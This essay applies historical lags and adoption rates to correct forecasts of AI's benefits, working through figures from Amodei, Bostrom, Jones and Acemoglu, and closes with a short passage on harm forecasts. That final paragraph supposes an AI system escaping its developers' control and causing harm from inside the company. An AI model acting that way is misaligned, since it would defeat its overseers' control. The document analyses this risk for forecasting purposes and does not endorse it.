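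Forty years, the time factory electrification took, is probably too long a forecast for AI, because AI doesn't need new buildings and most offices already have computers. But a firm that gives staff a chatbot and leaves every job as it was is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old drive shaft.

### What the waiting is for

Equipment has become the smallest cause of delay, at least for software. Programmers get a coding assistant as an update to a program already on their computers, and the first assistants went on general sale about a year after the first strong benchmark result. ECMWF could run an AI weather model beside its old one on equipment it already had. Equipment does cause delay when a system needs good lighting and a fast connection, as in the Thai clinics, or when each new customer needs another car fitted with sensors.

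Regulators have become somewhat faster too. In two studies of American drugs cited in the review by Morris and colleagues, the estimated time from the first human tests to approval fell from 8.2 years (published in 1991) to 7.5 (published in 2003). Most of the reduction was in the wait between application and approval, which fell from 1.9 years to 1.5. Japan also shortened its delays after a change of policy. AI devices in the US mostly take the 510(k) route, which saves years but gives up evidence from patients.

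Follow-up time in trials is harder to cut because it depends on how quickly the disease progresses. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022, and it took two more years of follow-up to see which cancers screening had missed. The analysis appeared in January 2026, so finishing and publishing it took about another year. In AIDS research, according to one study in the Morris review, the median trial took 2.6 years from registration to completion but 5.5 years to publication. Researchers could cut much of the time between completion and publication without shortening patient follow-up, and AI may help with some of the paperwork.

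The covid-19 vaccines show how far the remaining time can shrink. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines how 17 years might become 17 months. Britain authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Companies overlapped trial phases and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, while governments carried much of the financial risk. Infections were also so common that the trials collected enough cases within months, which trials for a slow cancer cannot do. The 11 months also exclude decades of earlier laboratory work on this type of vaccine.

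Trust in AI tools varies more with incentives than with evidence. Radiologists took up the older mammography software once Medicare paid more for it, years before the first large study of its effects. Waymo, by contrast, ran paid driverless trips for a closed group for about a year before opening them to the public. There is little sign of a general trend. The Census figures suggest that businesses start using AI sooner than they expect, but starting is easy and doesn't show that people trust the tool. Health workers in the Nigerian trial followed only a third of the advice they saw on screen.

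Reorganisation is the only cause of delay with no good evidence of improvement. The MASAI trial saved reading time by dropping the second reading of low-risk mammograms. The software made that change safe enough to try, but a screening programme still has to rewrite its protocol, agree who is responsible for a missed cancer and decide how to use the hours saved. In the United States, mammograms usually get only one reading, so the same software would save far less time.

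## Using the record to correct benefit forecasts

People who argue about the pace of AI development usually weigh a forecast of its benefits against a chance of disaster. The benefit forecasts range from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to lifespans of more than a thousand years. Forecasters disagree partly about how capable AI will become, which past cases can't settle. The rest of the disagreement is about how much of a capability turns into benefit, and how soon, and past cases are some guide to that.

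### Four forecasts

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. The 5 to 10 years begin once AI systems are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and run in millions of copies. After that, he thinks medicine could prevent Alzheimer's disease, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

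Amodei thinks that a few major discoveries, about one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. One example is CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often several each, and many could have come earlier. Biologists knew of the CRISPR system in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Amodei infers that talent is scarcer than laboratory time, so a large supply of AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts that the rate could rise a hundredfold, because some experiments have to be done one after another.

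He does account for the steps needed to get a treatment to patients. He expects a drug to take about a year from start to finish, because very effective drugs are easier to test and approve, and the covid-19 vaccines took nine months. He expects about half of the health gains to reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and assumes that new treatments generally come into use once they exist.

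The cancer prediction goes further than the trend he bases it on. Death rates have fallen by about 2% a year, which he says puts most cancer on course to disappear this century. But at that pace, the death rate would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% fall would take about 148 years.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch goes well, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. Launching now, as opposed to never, therefore raises life expectancy if

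(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk, given that about 170,000 people die every day. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and a little over nine years for a starting risk of 50%. He counts only people alive today and leaves future generations to later work.

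In these models, death rates fall the moment a launch succeeds. Bostrom expects medicine from AI just short of superintelligence to reduce deaths slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach the whole world. He doesn't apply this reasoning to the period after launch.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs faster economic growth from AI against the risk of human extinction. His simple model supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate, and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. He says he made up the 1%. If each doubling of income is worth the same to people however rich they are, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if it survives. If extra income loses value faster than that, as economists often assume,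 society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

In a second model, society faces a single extinction risk at the start. If the value of extra income falls at the faster rate, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for the growth alone, or up to 29% if AI also halves the death rate. The second limit is higher because longer lives make up for lost lives directly, while extra income does so less and less as people get richer. This model also assumes that the gains begin as soon as society adopts the AI.

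The lowest of the four estimates comes from another economist, Daron Acemoglu. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) puts the gain in American productivity at about 0.7% over ten years. It multiplies four numbers, and *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) sets out three of them. Language models can help with 19.9% of tasks, AI saves 27% of the labour cost of a task (the average of one study of call-centre staff and one of office workers), and labour is 57% of the total cost. The fourth is Acemoglu's assumption that only 23% of those tasks will be worth automating within ten years, a figure from a study of computer vision:

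0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

A follow-up with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), estimates about 20%. It replaces the 27% with 175%, a projection from experiments with newer models, and leaves out the 23%. Including the 23% would lower the estimate to about 4.6%.

Of the four formulas, only Acemoglu's has a separate term for the gap between what AI could do and what people will find worth using it for. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) cites research that found that this gap is large in several occupations.

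### Hinton and the radiologists

The deadlines for these forecasts have not yet passed, but both deadlines in a famous earlier one have. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten.

The claim about accuracy in Hinton's remark has held up fairly well for single tasks such as finding cancer on mammograms, but his claim about jobs was wrong. In Sweden's randomised trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and Britain's Royal College of Radiologists says the country needs more radiologists. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's work, and most programs look for only one or a few conditions. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about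 the timing but not the direction.

Specialist training takes around five years, so a country that had followed the advice would have had no new radiologists since about 2021. This would have harmed patients, even though the forecast was partly right about the technology.

One famous miss is weak evidence that forecasts are usually too optimistic, because people remember the misses. Some forecasts are too low. For example, in the Census Bureau's survey, American businesses were using AI more than they had predicted six months earlier.

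### Forecasting from a reference class

A forecaster can reason from the details of a new case, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the inside view, or from what happened in similar cases, which he called the outside view. Amodei's account of how biologists make discoveries is mostly an inside view. To take the outside view, a forecaster chooses a reference class, finds out how all its members fared, including the failures, and uses the spread of results as a first forecast. The forecaster then adjusts for whatever is unusual about the new case. People who plan from the details alone tend to be too optimistic, because they picture the steps they know about and leave out delays they can't foresee.

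The reference class has to match the stage the model has reached. If the model has only a benchmark result, the class is all models with a benchmark result, few of which ever reach patients. If it has already succeeded in a trial, most of those failures are no longer relevant. The class should also match the task. In intensive care, about a fifth of the studies of models that analyse images or video got beyond validation, but no studies of models that predict death did.

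It is tempting to multiply the published rates together. About 2% of intensive-care papers describe a model in a clinic, 81% of published trials succeeded, and 0.2% of FDA-cleared devices have public evidence on patient outcomes. The product is about 3 in 100,000, and it has no meaning. Multiplying works only when each rate starts from the survivors of the previous stage:

chance of reaching use = share that reach a trial × share of those that succeed × share of those that hospitals adopt

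Suppose that of 1,000 models, 20 reach a trial, 16 of those succeed, and hospitals adopt 8 of the 16. The three rates are 2%, 80% and 50%, and their product is 0.8%, which is correct because 8 in 1,000 reached use. Now suppose hospitals also use 392 tools that never had a trial. Only 8 of the 400 tools in use, or 2%, have had a successful trial. A forecaster who also multiplies by this 2% gets 0.016%, which is 50 times too low, because the 2% doesn't measure the chance that a tool in a trial will reach use.

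Correcting a benefit forecast requires the lag before the benefit appears and the realised share, which is the measured benefit divided by the claimed benefit. Nobody has measured an average realised share for AI systems. In individual cases, the share ranges from below zero, for the experienced developers whom AI tools slowed down, to roughly one, for AI weather models whose accuracy on past weather carried over to live forecasts. The calculations below therefore use invented inputs.

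### Correcting a claimed benefit

Suppose a company claims that its system will bring 100 units of benefit a year for 20 years, or 2,000 in all. A unit could be a hundred lives or a million dollars. The corrected figure is

benefit = 100 × realised share × (20 − lag)

With a realised share of 0.3 and a lag of 8 years, the benefit is 100 × 0.3 × 12 = 360. With a share of 0.8 and a lag of 2 years, it is 100 × 0.8 × 18 = 1,440. Changing one input at a time gives the other two results in the table.

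| | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Realised share 0.8 | 1,440 | 960 |
| Realised share 0.3 | 540 | 360 |

Starting from 1,440, the longer lag removes a third of the benefit, and the smaller share removes almost two thirds.

The formula treats the benefit as arriving all at once, although use of a new tool normally builds up over years. The lag should therefore run to the middle of the build-up, not to the first customer. If use grows steadily from nobody in year 4 to everybody in year 12, the total benefit is the same as if everybody had started in year 8.

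### The cost of a five-year delay

Suppose a pause delays the system's start by five years, from year 8 to year 13. At a realised share of 0.3, the system gives 30 units of benefit a year, so the loss from the pause is 150 units. Taking the company's claim at face value would put the loss at 500 units.

The lag doesn't affect the loss, because it delays both starting dates equally. With a lag of two years, the loss would still be 150 units. This holds only if the horizon, the last year that counts, is after year 13. Over ten years, the loss would be 60 units, because the system would produce 60 without the pause and nothing with it.

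Economists usually give later benefits less weight. With a discount rate of 3% a year and no end date, the cost of the delay is

100 × realised share × e^(−0.03 × lag) × (1 − e^(−0.03 × 5)) ÷ 0.03

The claim assumes a realised share of 1 and no lag, which gives a cost of 464. With a share of 0.3 and a lag of 8 years, the cost is 464 × 0.3 × 0.79, or about 110. The share reduces the cost to 30% of the claim, and the lag reduces what remains by only about a fifth. The lag would need to be about 40 years to reduce the cost as much as a share of 0.3 does.

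The lag matters more if part of the work can go ahead during the pause. Suppose three of the eight years go on jobs that don't need the new system, such as writing rules, setting up trial networks and training staff. If people do these during the pause, the system comes into use only two years late, and the undiscounted loss falls from 150 to 60. If they could do five years' worth, the pause would cause no loss.

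How much work can continue during a pause in AI development depends on what the pause stops. If developers stop training larger models, hospitals can keep testing existing ones, but drugs that haven't been designed yet can't enter trials. Narrow systems such as mammography software would be largely unaffected, so a forecast that counts their benefits as lost overstates the harm from a pause.

The correction changes how much a pause must reduce the chance of disaster to be worthwhile. If a disaster would mean a loss of 50,000 units and a pause a loss of 500, the pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 1 percentage point. If the loss from the pause is 150, it needs to lower the chance by more than 0.3 points.

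### The effect on Bostrom's and Jones's limits

The same corrections apply to the limits on acceptable risk. In the table below, a successful launch either brings its benefits eight years late or has only a 30% chance of bringing them at all. If it doesn't bring them, people go on living as they do now. The risk of extinction still comes at the start. The last column uses Jones's second model, with 10% growth, a halved death rate and the faster-falling value of income.

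| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | Bostrom, no discounting | Bostrom, 3% discounting | Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 97% | 44% | 29% |
| Benefits eight years late | 97% | 34% | 26% |
| 30% chance of benefits | 91% | 19% | 11% |
| Both corrections | 89% | 13% | 9% |

Without discounting, the corrections hardly change Bostrom's limit, because even a 30% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 448 years, far more than 40. A critic would have to challenge something else, such as his decision to leave out future generations. With discounting, the corrections matter a great deal. At a 3% discount rate, the two together reduce the limit from 44% to 13%.

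Jones's simple model is more sensitive to lower growth. In it, society should use the AI only if the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is more than the value of a year of life, which he puts at six times average yearly US consumption. His figures of 10% growth and 1% risk give a ratio of 10, which meets the condition. If AI delivers only 30% of that growth, the ratio falls to 3, and society should never start using the AI, no matter how much people value extra income.

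### Whether the past applies

One objection is that the past cases are the wrong reference class. Most were narrow programs that scored images or patient records, whereas Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs them and invents new methods. A more capable system might remove some of the obstacles that delayed the earlier ones.

The best evidence that AI is removing an obstacle comes from AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the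 current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Faster AI research produces benchmark results sooner, but it doesn't necessarily speed up the later steps. In AI research, the developers are also the users, and they can test an idea on a computer within days. Suppose an eight-year lag consists of two years of design and six years of trials, approval and adoption. Doubling the speed of design would save one year, and making design instant would save two.

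Amodei argues that trials will get shorter too, because much of their length comes from having to measure small effects. The statistics support him, because by the standard formula a trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group to confirm a fall in deaths from 20% to 18%, but only about 200 to confirm a fall from 20% to 10%. The smaller trial can recruit its patients much faster. But diseases would not progress any faster, so testing whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's would still take years, however well the drug worked.

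He accepts this for drugs against ageing, and hopes for biomarkers, which are early measurements that predict the final outcome. Biomarkers would have to keep predicting that outcome after drugs began to target them. The adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy may have stopped predicting outcomes once software began to raise it directly.

His window of 5 to 10 years depends heavily on how long a trial programme takes. He allows a few tries for each problem. Three tries in sequence would fit if each took a year. But American drugs have taken about 7.5 years from the first human tests to approval, and at that pace three tries would take more than 22 years. The assumption that medicine readily adopts what works is also doubtful, because clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks reached only a fifth of eligible patients in 18 years.

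Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call the opposing view technological determinism and cite Amodei's prediction of a compressed century as an example. This is only partly fair, because Amodei lists the obstacles himself. The two sides disagree mostly about how large those obstacles are and how quickly AI can get around them.

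Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. This is compatible with the doubling at Anthropic, because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

But they don't treat past delays as fixed. They call the bottleneck in clinical trials a starting point, and ask whether computer simulation or redesigned regulation could make drug testing faster. If so, a forecast that assumes the same delays would be too pessimistic.

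Economic theory doesn't settle the matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Jones in which growth doesn't take off even after AI has automated much of production and research, because "weak link" tasks hold up everything else. It also describes a model in which growth can take off despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. The two differ on how quickly the remaining human tasks are automated, which is an empirical question.

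A sensible forecast splits the lag into steps and changes the estimate only for steps where there is evidence of change. At present that means using shorter times for writing software and designing molecules, and historical times for trials and adoption. The trial estimate should come down if AI-designed drugs start getting through trials faster than other drugs. There is no evidence of this yet, and development times across the drug industry grew longer in 2025.

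### Forecasts of harm

People also infer danger from test scores, for instance when a model does well on questions about viruses or computer hacking. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's risks, repeats the definition of powerful AI from his essay on its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues say that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share the determinist view.

Correcting only the benefit forecast can reverse a decision. In Jones's simple model, cutting growth to 30% of the forecast makes the AI not worth using. If the yearly risk also falls to 30% of its assumed value, the ratio of growth to risk returns to 10 and society should use it. So whether to apply the same discount to harm forecasts matters as much as the size of the discount.

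The same corrections apply to forecasts of harms that depend on wide use. An AI system can cause wrong diagnoses, lost jobs or fading skills only if organisations adopt it, so a hospital that never uses the system avoids these harms as well as missing the benefits.

Deliberate misuse is different because an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval, a hospital's budget or the trust of its staff. Those parts of the lag disappear, although attackers still need materials, money and practical skill. One success may also be enough. Suppose 100 groups attempt an attack, and a benchmark suggests that each has a 3% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. If practical obstacles cut each group's chance by 70%, to 0.9%, which is equivalent to a realised share of 0.3, the overall chance is still 60%. With only ten groups, the same cut lowers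 the overall chance from 26% to 9%, a reduction of nearly 70%.

An AI system that escapes its developers' control might not need to be widely used to cause harm either. The harm could begin inside the company that built it, so the years hospitals take to adopt software are a poor guide to how soon it could happen. There is also no equivalent of a trial registry for attempted attacks or losses of control, so forecasters have no set of past cases for estimating how much to discount these risks.
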